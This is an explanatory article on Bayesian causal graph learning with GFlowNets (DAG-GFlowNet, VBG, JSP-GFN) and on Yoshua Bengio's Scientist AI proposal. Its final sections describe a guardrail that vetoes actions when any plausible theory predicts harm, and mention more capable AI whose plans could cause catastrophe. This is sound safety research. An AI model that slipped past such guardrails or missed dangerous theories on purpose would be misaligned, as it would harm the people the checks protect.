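# Bayesian causal structure learning with GFlowNets and its role in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

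## How can a neural network infer a distribution over causal graphs?

Causal structure learning, or causal discovery, means working out from data which variables in a system directly influence which others. For example, a biologist who has measured a dozen proteins in thousands of cells may want to know which proteins activate which. Most methods return a single diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. Bayesian methods instead aim to assign a probability to every possible diagram, so the result shows how much uncertainty remains given the data.

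*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis et al., 2022) introduced DAG-GFlowNet, a method that trains a neural network to sample causal graphs, each with a frequency close to its probability given the data. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, has since proposed Scientist AI, a much more general system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. He thinks it would be safer partly because it would keep considering many explanations.

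### Graphs, causes and data

The diagrams are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs): sets of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a variable, and the variables with arrows into it are its parents. A Bayesian network combines a DAG with a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities for every setting of its parents. Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of any complete set of values:

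P(X₁, …, X_d) = P(X₁ | Pa(X₁)) × … × P(X_d | Pa(X_d)),

where Pa(X) stands for the parents of X. The missing arrows carry the information. In the chain A → B → C there is no arrow from A to C, which means that A and C are conditionally independent given B: for someone who already knows B, learning A adds nothing about C.

A Bayesian network need not be causal. Deleu (2024), in his doctoral thesis *Generative Flow Networks*, illustrates this with the weather and a barometer. High readings go with good weather, and a Bayesian network with the arrow weather → reading describes the daily records exactly as well as one with the arrow reading → weather. But if someone pushes the needle up by hand, the weather doesn't change. Statisticians call such an act an intervention and write it do(reading = high). The probability of sunshine given a high reading is large, but given do(reading = high) it is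 just the ordinary probability of sunshine. In a causal graph, an arrow means direct influence, so we can also use the graph to predict the results of interventions. Setting a variable by hand removes the arrows into it and leaves every other rule unchanged.

Observational data often cannot determine the direction of an arrow, no matter how much of it there is. With two variables, P(A)P(B | A) and P(B)P(A | B) both equal the joint probability P(A, B), so A → B and B → A can produce the same data. Larger graphs fall into Markov equivalence classes, sets of DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. Two DAGs belong to the same class exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet at a third. So A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are equivalent, while A → B ← C is not, because it makes A and C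 independent until B is known. Interventions can distinguish between equivalent graphs, as can extra assumptions about the noise, such as a linear model in which every variable has noise of the same variance.

A method that returns one graph must pick arbitrarily from the equivalence class, which matters to anyone who plans to act on the result. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that scientific datasets are often small, so one theory may score best only because there is little evidence. Graphs from quite different equivalence classes can score almost as well.

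Bayes' rule handles both kinds of doubt at once. For a graph G and a dataset D,

P(G | D) = P(D | G) P(G) / P(D).

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the graph given the data. P(G) is the prior, which may for instance favour graphs with few arrows. P(D | G) is the marginal likelihood, the fit of the graph to the data, averaged over all the numerical rules that could go with it. If each graph instead received the score of its best-fitting set of rules, the densest graphs would always score highest.

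The denominator, P(D), is hard to compute because it is the sum of P(D | G)P(G) over every possible graph, and the number of graphs grows very quickly with the number of nodes. There are 3 DAGs on two labelled nodes, 25 on three, 29,281 on five, about 10¹⁸ on ten and about 10⁷² on twenty. Deleu and colleagues put the limit of exhaustive enumeration at about five nodes. Dynamic programming can avoid listing every graph when the scores have a convenient form, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of variables. For larger problems, researchers approximate the posterior, traditionally with Markov chain Monte Carlo (a random walk from graph to graph) or with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it.

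### Building a graph one arrow at a time

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural sampler that builds an object step by step. Its training aims at one property: the sampler should produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. Early work applied the idea to molecules, assembled from fragments. The score goes by the name of reward, a term from reinforcement learning, but in DAG-GFlowNet it has nothing to do with success in the world. It is

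R(G) = P(G) P(D | G),

the numerator of Bayes' rule. Since P(D) is the same for every graph, a sampler that draws graphs in proportion to R draws them from the posterior, and nobody ever has to compute P(D).

The sampler starts with all d variables and no arrows. At each step, the network outputs a probability of stopping and, if the sampler continues, a probability for each arrow it could add. The sampler draws its next action at random from these probabilities. If it stops, the current graph is the sample; otherwise, it adds the chosen arrow and repeats the process. The sampler can stop at any step, even before adding an arrow, because every intermediate graph is a valid DAG with its own reward, whereas a partly built molecule may not be a valid molecule.

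A mask prevents the network from adding arrows that would create a loop, so every sampled graph is acyclic. Alongside the graph, the program stores a table of which variables can reach which others by following arrows. It forbids X → Y if that arrow already exists or if Y can already reach X. If the graph contains A → B → C, for example, C → A gets probability zero. After each addition, the program updates the table in roughly d² simple operations for d variables, without searching the graph for cycles again.

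The whole process has its own graph, the construction map, which is much larger than the causal graph under construction. Each point on the map is an entire DAG, and each step adds one arrow to it. For three variables, the map has 25 points (one DAG with no arrows, six with one, twelve with two and six with three) and 48 steps between them. Like a DAG, the map has no loops, but in its case this is because the sampler never removes an arrow and so can't return to an earlier point.

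A DAG with k arrows can be built in k! ways, because its arrows can be added in any order. If training made the probability of each route to a graph G proportional to R(G), a graph with three arrows would turn up six times too often relative to the empty graph, and one with ten arrows more than three million times too often. Deleu finds a bias of this sort in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a variant that rewards varied behaviour and would otherwise suit the task well.

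The remedy is a backward probability, P_B(G | G′). For a graph G′, it assigns a probability to each graph G that could have come just before it, with one such graph for each arrow that could have been added last. DAG-GFlowNet makes these probabilities equal, so if G′ has k arrows, each possible predecessor gets 1/k. The probability of any one route back to the empty graph is then 1/k × 1/(k − 1) × … × 1 = 1/k!. The k! routes therefore split the graph's reward equally, and their total is R(G′).

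### The balance condition

The "flow" in the name suggests how to find the right forward probabilities. Imagine water entering the construction map at the empty graph and running along the steps, with an amount F(G) passing through each point G. Some of it drains out where the sampler stops, and the amount that drains at G should equal the reward:

F(G) P(stop | G) = R(G).

The rest runs on. Along a step from G to G′, the amount that leaves G must match the share of the water at G′ that came from G:

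F(G) P(G′ | G) = F(G′) P_B(G | G′).

The first equation gives F(G) = R(G) / P(stop | G), and the same holds for G′. Putting both into the second equation removes F altogether and leaves the detailed-balance condition of Deleu and colleagues:

R(G′) P_B(G | G′) P(stop | G) = R(G) P(G′ | G) P(stop | G′).

If this holds for every step on the map, the sampler stops at each graph G with probability proportional to R(G). Deleu also proves that once P_B is fixed, exactly one set of positive forward probabilities satisfies the condition everywhere. We can see why by working backwards from the graphs to which no legal arrow can be added. The sampler must stop at such a graph, so P(stop | G) = 1. These values determine the probabilities one step earlier, and so on back to the empty graph.

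On any but the smallest map no one can solve the equations in this way, so a network learns an approximate solution. The loss for a single step is

[ log ( R(G′) P_B(G | G′) P(stop | G) / ( R(G) P(G′ | G) P(stop | G′) ) ) ]²,

which is zero when the two sides agree and grows as their ratio departs from 1. Because of the logarithm, an error by a factor of two costs the same between two very improbable graphs as between two very probable ones.

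Only the ratio R(G′)/R(G) enters the loss, and this makes training cheap. With the usual priors the reward is modular, meaning that log R(G) is a sum of local scores, one for each variable, and each local score depends only on that variable and its parents. G′ differs from G by a single arrow, say X_i → X_j, so only X_j has a new parent and every other term cancels:

log R(G′) − log R(G) = LocalScore(X_j | Pa(X_j) and X_i) − LocalScore(X_j | Pa(X_j)).

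In a network of twenty variables, nineteen of the twenty terms cancel. But the local scores need a marginal likelihood with an exact formula, which exists for only a handful of models. DAG-GFlowNet uses two of these models, one for linear relations with Gaussian noise and one for variables that take a few discrete values. It also assumes that the data record every relevant variable. The causal reading of the arrows depends heavily on this assumption, because if an unmeasured third factor affects both A and B, the true explanation of their correlation is not among the graphs the sampler can build.

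### Training the sampler

The balance condition must hold at every step on the map, so the training data can come from any source, as long as every step has some chance of being included. The program collects steps by running the current sampler, with some random moves mixed in so that it also visits graphs the sampler would rarely reach. It stores these steps in a replay buffer, a memory from which it draws batches for the loss. In the version that Deleu describes, the moves are entirely random at first and become less random as the sampler improves.

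The condition contains a stopping probability on each side, and both can shrink towards zero together while the condition still holds. Only graphs with no legal arrow left to add, where the sampler must stop, fix the scale of these probabilities, and such graphs rarely turn up in training. The sampler could therefore learn to keep adding arrows until no more are allowed, whatever the rewards. The remedy, borrowed from reinforcement learning, is to compute P(stop | G′) with a separate copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, so that the two probabilities cannot shrink together.

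The network is a Linear Transformer. It takes as input all d² ordered pairs of variables, each marked according to whether that arrow is present, and has two outputs, one for whether to stop and one for which arrow to add. Twenty variables make 400 inputs, and an ordinary Transformer, which compares every input with every other, would need 160,000 comparisons in each layer. The linear version avoids this growth. Unlike a table of probabilities, a network can also apply what it learns from the graphs it has visited to graphs it has not. Training can visit only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁷² DAGs on twenty variables, so the method depends on the network generalizing well.

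This is a form of amortized inference, which means training a network once so that it can then answer many inference queries with little further computation. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the computationally intensive search happens during training, and afterwards each sample takes only one short run of the sampler. To estimate the probability that A directly influences B, one can draw a thousand graphs and calculate the fraction that contain the arrow A → B. The same graphs can be used to answer any other question about the structure. However, the original DAG-GFlowNet has to be retrained for each new dataset, because its reward depends on one fixed dataset and it therefore learns to sample from only one posterior.

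### Two variables, worked through

A case with only two variables, A and B, can be solved by hand. There are three DAGs: no arrow, A → B, and B → A. Suppose their rewards are 1, 4.5 and 4.5. The rewards add up to 10, so the posterior probabilities are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. These numbers are invented, but the tie is realistic. The scores in DAG-GFlowNet give equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood, so with an even prior no amount of observational data would distinguish A → B from B → A.

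The sampler begins at the empty graph, G₀. Write p for its probability of stopping there and q for its probability of adding A → B. Once A → B is in place, B → A would close a loop, so the sampler must stop and P(stop | A → B) = 1. The graph has one arrow and only one possible predecessor, so P_B = 1. The balance condition becomes

4.5 × 1 × p = 1 × q × 1,

or q = 4.5p. The same calculation for B → A gives the same value. The three probabilities at the empty graph must sum to 1, so p + 4.5p + 4.5p = 10p = 1. Hence p = 0.1 and q = 0.45. A perfectly trained sampler stops at once one time in ten and adds each arrow 45 times in a hundred, which is exactly the posterior.

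Minimizing the loss leads to these probabilities from any starting point. An untrained network might give each of the three options a probability of one third. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 4.5 instead of 1, and the loss is about 2.3 for each arrow. Training can reduce this loss only by making the arrows more likely relative to stopping. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.45, the ratio is 1 and the loss is zero.

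Ordinary reinforcement learning, given the same rewards, would train the network to maximize average reward. Always drawing A → B gives an average of 4.5, as does always drawing B → A or any mixture of the two, so the objective doesn't favour an even split. Training may settle on one arrow just because of the starting weights. The GFlowNet sampler has a lower average reward, 4.15, because it returns the empty graph a tenth of the time. But if the reward maximizer settled on A → B, someone who relied on that graph and set A by hand, certain that B would respond, would be acting on a hypothesis with a probability of 0.45.

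## How accurate is the method, and what have later versions added?

The main alternatives to DAG-GFlowNet are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) and variational inference. At each step of its random walk, MCMC proposes a small change to the current graph, such as adding or removing an arrow, and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the two graphs' posterior probabilities, in which P(D) cancels. Over enough steps, it visits each graph in proportion to its posterior probability, but this can take a very long time because the walk often has to cross improbable graphs to get from one probable region to another. A GFlowNet sampler builds each graph from scratch, so its samples don't depend on one another.

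Variational methods work best for continuous quantities, and it is hard to design one that rules out loops. DiBS, a variational method from 2021, only penalizes loops, so the graphs it returns sometimes contain them. BCD Nets, from the same year, avoids loops by ordering the variables and allowing arrows only from earlier variables to later ones.

### Where the exact answer is known

With five variables, a computer can score every DAG and calculate the posterior exactly. Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 randomly generated graphs, drawing 100 data points from each. They trained a DAG-GFlowNet on each dataset and compared its estimates of three kinds of probability with the exact values: that an arrow runs from A to B, that some path of arrows leads from A to B, and that B is in A's Markov blanket (the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others irrelevant to A). The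 estimates correlated strongly with the exact values for all three.

Deleu later compared the whole distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On five variables, the divergence was about 0.0005 for DAG-GFlowNet. It was 0.31 for the same kind of sampler trained with a standard variational objective, and 0.28 for one trained with a different GFlowNet loss, but only on graphs it had just produced itself. When Deleu trained with that second GFlowNet loss on more varied moves, the divergence also fell to about 0.0005. So the accuracy seems to come less from the flow equations themselves than from the fact that they allow training on moves from any source. A sampler that learns only from its own output gets little practice on graphs it rarely produces.

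These results are very good, but they are for very small graphs. The divergence for DAG-GFlowNet grew almost ninetyfold between three variables and five, so the five-variable figure is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be with twenty.

### Twenty variables

Nobody can compute the exact distribution over graphs with twenty variables, so Deleu and colleagues tested how well each method recovered the true graph from simulated data. They generated 25 datasets of 100 points each from random linear models with about 40 arrows.

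The experiments used two standard measures of accuracy. The expected structural Hamming distance (E-SHD) is the average number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn a sampled graph into the true one, so lower is better. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that the method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen arrow from the true graph than to a randomly chosen possible arrow that isn't in it, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

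DAG-GFlowNet was competitive on both measures with MCMC, variational methods and bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times and runs an ordinary single-graph algorithm on each resample. It remained competitive at 50 variables, though its results varied more between datasets. Deleu and colleagues think this was partly because the network no longer fitted the balance condition closely.

Neither measure really tests what the method is for. With only 100 data points, the true graph may not be among the most probable ones. A method that always returned the true graph would get a perfect score while expressing no uncertainty. E-SHD also favours graphs with few arrows. As Deleu points out, a program that ignored the data and always returned the empty graph would get an E-SHD of about 40 in this test.

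A better check uses Bayes' rule. If the sampler is accurate, the logarithm of its probability of producing a graph should equal the log reward minus a constant, so plotting one against the other should give a line with a slope of 1. The sampler's probability takes some work to estimate, since the arrows in a 40-arrow graph can be added in 40! orders. Deleu added up the probabilities of the most likely orders and estimated the rest from a random sample. For 1,000 sampled graphs, the slope was close to 1.

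But those 1,000 graphs all came from the sampler, so the check can show that the sampler gives the right relative probabilities to the graphs it finds. It can't reveal a missing mode, which is a graph that is probable under the true posterior but that the sampler almost never produces. Deleu therefore claims accuracy only around the modes that the sampler captures.

### Protein signalling

The best-known test on real data in this field uses a 2005 experiment by Karen Sachs and colleagues, who measured 11 signalling proteins in individual human immune cells. Deleu and colleagues first used the 853 cells from the control condition and compared the sampled graphs with the 17-arrow graph that Sachs and colleagues had inferred. The results were poor for every method. The last row, for the empty graph, follows from the definitions.

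| Method | Average number of arrows | E-SHD (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCD Nets | 4.1 | 18.1 | 0.510 |
| Bootstrap PC | 7.8 | 20.7 | 0.520 |
| Gadget (MCMC) | 10.6 | 21.8 | 0.479 |
| Structure MCMC | 11.0 | 22.7 | 0.508 |
| Bootstrap GES | 11.1 | 23.1 | 0.548 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.3 | 22.9 | 0.541 |
| DiBS | 12.6 | 23.3 | 0.518 |
| Empty graph | 0 | 17 | 0.500 |

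The empty graph has a better E-SHD than every method, and ranking the methods by E-SHD gives almost the same order as ranking them by number of arrows. The AUROC scores are all close to chance, which is too low to be explained by uncertainty about the arrows' directions alone. Observational data often can't determine those directions, but a method that found all 17 connected pairs and gave both directions of each the same probability would still score about 0.91.

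The reference graph may be part of the problem. Researchers dispute whether it describes the cells completely or even realistically, and biological systems often contain feedback, which no acyclic graph can represent. A linear model may also be a poor fit for these proteins. Whatever the cause, the test gives little reason to prefer one method to another.

BCD Nets had the best E-SHD of the seven methods but returned only two different graphs in 1,000 draws. DAG-GFlowNet, like the MCMC methods, returned graphs from many Markov equivalence classes, and often several from the same class, as it should when the data can't distinguish between those graphs. However, structure MCMC found a class with a higher score than any that DAG-GFlowNet sampled.

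Sachs and colleagues had also treated some of the cells with chemicals that activate or inhibit particular proteins. Deleu and colleagues trained DAG-GFlowNet on 5,400 measurements from nine conditions, six of them interventions, assuming that each chemical affected only its intended target. The AUROC rose to 0.700, against 0.665 for structure MCMC. Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy had earlier used dynamic programming to calculate the exact probability of each arrow, and those probabilities scored 0.816. The data therefore supported a considerably better ranking than DAG-GFlowNet found. Its graphs also had about 31 arrows on average, nearly twice as many as the reference graph.

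### Why more data makes training harder

The method struggles with more data because the network becomes harder to train. Each step of the loss compares the rewards of two graphs that differ by one arrow, and the difference between their log rewards grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations. Suppose an arrow improves the log-likelihood by 0.05 per observation. Adding it multiplies the reward by about 150 with 100 observations, and by about 10¹¹⁷ with 5,400. Other arrows reduce the reward just as drastically, and the network has to match all these ratios with its own probabilities.

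Rescaling the log rewards, a common step in many machine learning problems, would change the distribution being sampled. Dividing every log reward by ten makes the target the posterior raised to the power of one tenth, so a graph 1,000 times as probable as another would turn up only about twice as often. One option is to begin training with this flattened distribution and gradually restore the real one. Another is to scale the network's outputs with the size of the dataset, which Deleu found to work in some cases, though it made training less stable.

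The method is therefore easiest to train on small and medium-sized datasets, which are also the ones that leave the most uncertainty to represent.

### Adding the mechanisms

A graph shows which variables influence which others, but not by how much. Predicting the result of an intervention also requires the mechanisms, the numerical rules that connect each variable to its parents. DAG-GFlowNet averages over these rules to compute its reward but does not return them. Two later methods infer the mechanisms along with the graph by approximating P(G, θ | D), where θ are the parameters of the mechanisms.

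The first is VBG, short for Variational Bayes-DAG-GFlowNet, which Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes*, designed for linear relations with Gaussian noise. It alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps its current distribution q(θ | G) over the strengths of the arrows fixed and trains a GFlowNet over graphs with the reward

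log R(G) = w × E[log P(D | θ, G)] − KL(q(θ | G) ‖ P(θ | G)) + log P(G).

The first term measures how well the graph fits the data, averaged over the plausible strengths. The second penalizes strengths that depart from the prior, and the third is the prior over graphs. In the second step, VBG samples graphs from the GFlowNet and uses them to update the distribution over strengths. For linear models, this update has an exact formula, similar to the one for ordinary Bayesian regression but averaged over the sampled graphs. The updated distribution changes the reward, so the GFlowNet then trains again.

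This simplicity makes VBG less accurate. VBG stores one distribution for the strength of each arrow and uses it in every graph that contains the arrow, although the right strength depends on what else is in the graph. For example, if the true graph is A → B → C, the arrow A → C has to account for A's whole effect on C in a graph where A is the only parent of C, but should have a strength near zero in a graph where B is also a parent. A single distribution can only be a compromise between the two, and Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suspect that this biases VBG's results. They also set the weight w to 0.1 to keep the posterior from collapsing onto a single answer, which in effect counts 100 observations as ten when scoring a graph. Even perfect training would therefore not give the exact posterior.

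They tested VBG on random graphs of 5, 20 and 50 variables, with 100 data points for each graph. It did well on 5 and 20 variables but fell behind other methods on 50. On held-out data, which tests the graph and the mechanisms together, bootstrapping with GES was best at every size.

The second method does everything with one GFlowNet. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, call it JSP-GFN. The sampler first builds a graph arrow by arrow, as before. When it stops, it draws the parameters from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the network computes from the finished graph. The reward is now

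R(G, θ) = P(D | θ, G) P(θ | G) P(G),

and the balance condition for two graphs that differ by one arrow becomes

R(G′, θ′) P_B(G | G′) P(θ | G) = R(G, θ) P(G′ | G) P(θ′ | G′).

This is the DAG-GFlowNet condition, except that the probability of stopping at G is replaced by the probability of stopping there and then drawing θ. In the second equation, P(θ | G) is the learned probability of drawing θ after stopping at G. In the reward, it is the prior.

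Because the reward contains specific parameters, the program no longer has to average over all possible ones. It needs only the likelihood for one set, which is easy to compute even if each mechanism is a neural network. Training can also use small random batches of data. Once G and θ are fixed, the observations are independent, so their log-likelihoods add up and a batch gives an unbiased estimate of the total. DAG-GFlowNet can't use batches this way, because when the parameters are unknown, each observation carries information about them and therefore about the other observations.

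With five variables, JSP-GFN's arrow probabilities had a correlation of 0.998 with the exact ones, compared with about 0.82 for both VBG and BCD Nets. Two versions of MCMC had correlations below 0.1. That is surprisingly low for such a small problem, probably because the chains hadn't converged, so the comparison with MCMC deserves little weight.

Results on graphs with 20 variables are mixed. Deleu and colleagues found that JSP-GFN predicted held-out data better than any other method tested on linear models, and was competitive on non-linear models with 2,220 parameters. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues found that it did worse than VBG on linear graphs of the same size. The two groups, which share several members, generated their data differently. In the VBG tests, arrow strengths were between 0.5 and 2, positive or negative, whereas the JSP-GFN tests drew them from a standard normal distribution,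 so many were close to zero. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suggest that stronger arrows produced larger values in the data and made JSP-GFN unstable. If so, its accuracy depends on the size of the values in the data, which has little to do with how hard the causal question is.

Deleu and colleagues also returned to the protein data, this time with 4,200 measurements from seven experiments. When they again compared log probability with log reward, the slope was no longer close to 1, which meant that JSP-GFN was underestimating the probability of the graphs and parameters it sampled. On a random subset of 100 measurements, the slope was much closer to 1. JSP-GFN therefore still had the earlier method's difficulty with large datasets. Batches reduce the computation in each training step, but the rewards still vary just as widely.

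The largest graph in the JSP-GFN paper has 61 genes, with 2,628 observations and 61,671 parameters. On held-out data, JSP-GFN had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of about 265,000, against more than a million for the better of two MCMC methods. On the protein data, the better MCMC method was slightly ahead. There is no exact posterior to compare against for 61 genes, so the gene result shows that JSP-GFN predicts well compared with MCMC, but not whether its arrows or its uncertainty are correct.

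Another weakness is that the normal distribution over parameters has only one peak. In a mechanism with five hidden units, for instance, all 120 orderings of the units give the same predictions, so the true posterior has many equally high peaks. JSP-GFN can cover only one of them well. Deleu and colleagues suggest using a more flexible generative model instead.

### Feedback, hidden causes and equivalence classes

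Other extensions relax the assumptions about the graph itself. DynGFN (2023) handles feedback by spreading it over time. Variable A can influence variable B a moment later, and B can then influence A, so the graph over time contains no loop. DynGFN samples graphs but gives each one a single best set of parameters, so it doesn't represent uncertainty about the mechanisms.

Ancestral GFlowNet allows for hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that affect two or more of the measured ones, and uses expert feedback to narrow down the possibilities. CPDAG-GFN, from 2025, samples whole equivalence classes instead of individual DAGs, as Deleu and colleagues had suggested in 2022. This avoids unnecessary work on differences that observational data can't resolve.

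### One dataset or many

DAG-GFlowNet amortizes inference only within one dataset. If a biologist measures another thousand cells, the sampler has to be retrained, though Deleu suggests training could start from the old weights.

Other researchers amortize across datasets. They simulate data from a very large number of artificial systems and train a network to infer each system's structure from its data. The trained network then takes a new dataset and returns an answer in a single pass. AVICI, from 2022, was an early example, and recent prior-fitted networks and causal foundation models follow the same principle. For someone with many datasets to analyse, this is far more convenient than training a new GFlowNet for each.

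If real data look unlike the simulations AVICI was trained on, the network may give a poor answer with no warning. DAG-GFlowNet has an explicit reward for every graph, so a user can at least check the sampled graphs against that reward. Unlike AVICI, it also guarantees that every sample is acyclic.

It is hard to say whether AVICI or the GFlowNet approach is more accurate without a test of both on the same datasets. Deleu's thesis lists AVICI in a table of features but doesn't test it, and the VBG and JSP-GFN experiments don't include it either.

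Work from 2026 uses DAG-GFlowNet's samples as the starting distribution for expert elicitation, in which specialists contribute knowledge that the data don't contain.

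## Why does Bengio think an AI should keep many theories in view?

Bengio connected the graph work to AI safety in a May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*. He proposed an AI that would generate theories about the world without acting in it, and he cited DAG-GFlowNet as his first example of a neural network that approximates Bayesian inference. He set out the argument more fully in February 2024, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He most wants to prevent an AI from confidently predicting that an action is safe when it would be catastrophic.

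### From ambiguous data to a cautious AI

Even infinite observational data may not identify a single causal graph, only a Markov equivalence class of them. Bengio thinks much the same is true of theories in general. Several may explain everything observed so far but predict different results from a new action.

His next premise is that training is likely to make a network settle on one theory and ignore most of the others. Maximum likelihood, the usual first stage of training for language models, adjusts a network to make the training data as probable as possible. Once the network fits the data with one explanation, representing a second doesn't improve the fit. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, as in the two-variable example. Bengio infers the premise from these training objectives and doesn't measure how often large networks settle on one theory. When a network does, nobody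 can read off its weights which theory it is.

If that one theory is wrong, the network may be confidently wrong about harm. Bengio's alternative is to infer the posterior P(H | D) over theories H. He suggests writing theories as computer programs of any length, so that the set includes the correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could put together. The prior favours short programs:

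P(H) ∝ 2^(−L),

where L is the length of the theory's description in bits, so each additional bit halves the prior. Theories that fit the data badly end up with almost no posterior probability. Bengio calls the ones that remain plausible.

Suppose the correct theory is among the plausible ones. If no plausible theory predicts that an action would cause major harm, then the correct theory does not predict it either, and the action is safe. An AI that rejects an action whenever any plausible theory predicts major harm will therefore never cause a disaster of this kind. The argument is valid, but it requires a set of theories broad enough to contain the correct one, and data that are not consistently misleading. Bengio states the latter as an assumption.

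Bengio would treat the meaning of "harm" the same way. People would describe in ordinary language what they want to avoid, perhaps by pointing to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the AI would keep every plausible interpretation of the text.

Bengio wants the prior to favour causal theories, because actions are interventions. He cites the work on causal graphs as evidence that a network can generate such theories, writing that it could generate causal graphs "as we have shown on a small scale already". For theories about the world at large, he proposes a research plan in the post.

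### A veto for the minority

Suppose doctors are considering a drug that blocks protein A, and three theories fit the data equally well. Their descriptions take 20, 21 and 23 bits. Real theories would be much longer, but only the differences in length matter. The priors are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1, so the posterior probabilities are about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. The two shorter theories predict no serious harm. The longest adds an arrow from A to heart rhythm, and under it the drug has a 90% chance of killing the patient.

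Someone who relied on the most probable theory would see no danger. Averaging over the three theories gives a risk of 0.9/13, or about 7%, so a rule that rejected actions with an average risk above 10% would allow the drug. The veto would block it because of the longest theory, provided that a theory with a probability of 0.08 counts as plausible.

The formula in the post is slightly different from this rule. It rejects an action a in a context c if, for some theory H,

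P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

The left side is the theory's posterior probability multiplied by the probability of harm according to that theory. The sum of these products over all theories is the average risk, so no single product can exceed it. With the same threshold, the formula therefore never blocks an action that averaging would allow, and it can be much more lenient. If a hundred theories with a probability of 0.001 each all predict certain disaster, the average risk is 10%, but none would trigger a threshold of 1%. A real veto needs two thresholds, one for how plausible a theory must be and another for how much harm it must predict.

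Finding a theory that predicts an action will cause harm is a hard search problem. Bengio proposes sampling from P(H | harm, a, c, D), which means assuming the action caused harm and generating the most likely explanations. If a good search finds no plausible theory of this kind, that is some evidence that the action is safe. A mathematical proof that no such theory exists would be better, and his collaborator David Dalrymple planned to work on that.

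### Why missing modes are the dangerous errors

No computer could list all these theories, so Bengio would train a network to sample them, as DAG-GFlowNet samples graphs. He prefers amortized inference to MCMC because a network can generalize to theories it has never generated. The network trains on candidate theories, scored by prior times likelihood, and a computer can produce as many of these as time allows. A larger network trained for longer can therefore get closer to the posterior without new observations. In a later post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio writes that this needs "only" unlimited compute, not unlimited data. He hopes this approach would make AI safer as computers improve, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios more powerful AI is more dangerous.

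But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and DAG-GFlowNet became harder to train as its datasets grew. Any real network will make errors, which Bengio divides into three kinds.

In the mildest kind of error, the network generates the right theories but gets their probabilities somewhat wrong. More training helps, and the remaining training error gives an idea of how wide a safety margin to leave.

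Spurious modes are theories that the network rates as plausible even though the data count against them. They can lead the AI to reject harmless actions, but it can still reject harmful ones because the correct theory remains among those it considers. Spurious modes are also fairly easy to find, since a program can sample theories from the network and check each one against the data.

The dangerous errors are modes of the posterior that the sampler misses. If the sampler in the drug example never produced the 23-bit theory, the estimated risk would fall from 7% to zero and the doctors would go ahead. Drawing more samples from it wouldn't help. The same estimated posterior would also be used to propose actions and to check them, so the check would leave out the missing theory too.

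Bengio's first remedy is off-policy exploration, which means training the network on theories from a sampler that explores more widely, as well as on theories the network samples itself. When this sampler finds a high-scoring theory that the network considers improbable, the loss is large and training corrects the network. Off-policy exploration seemed to account for DAG-GFlowNet's accuracy on five variables. It can reduce the number of missing modes, but no one can be sure that none remain.

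His other remedy is to give the AI every theory that humans have already written down. The AI could cite these theories instead of spelling them out, so their descriptions would be short. Picking one document out of a hundred million takes only about 27 bits. Bengio argues that the network could then miss only theories that humans had missed too. This would help with familiar dangers, but less with a plan devised by an AI more capable than people, since the literature may contain no theory of how such a plan could go wrong.

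### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about the veto in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the theories to a committee whose members' views all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the correct member is in the minority, a majority vote fails, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is still at least as high as the correct member's. The theorems adapt this reasoning to theories that differ in plausibility.

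One theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It also assumes a countable set of distinct theories, one of which, H*, is true and has a prior above zero. For a possible action x, let H̃ be the theory with the largest product P(H | D) P(harm | x, H, D). After enough observations,

P(harm | x, H*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, H̃, D).

The proof relies on H* becoming the most probable theory with enough data. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data required, so a user can't tell whether the bound holds yet. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes later.

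The other theorem drops independence. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. In the drug example, the 23-bit theory has 1/13 of the total, so it stays in the set if α is 0.05 and drops out if α is 0.1. If α is less than δ × P(H*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, H*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, H, D) among the theories kept,

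for every action and at every moment, with no waiting period. This works because the true theory is unlikely to look very bad for long stretches of its own data. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The drawback is over-caution. Nobody knows P(H*), so the user has to guess a safe value for α, and a simplicity prior can make that value extremely small. If the true theory has a prior of 2^(−100) and δ is 1%, α has to be below about 10^(−32). A set that inclusive would contain a great many improbable theories, and any one of them could block a harmless action by predicting disaster.

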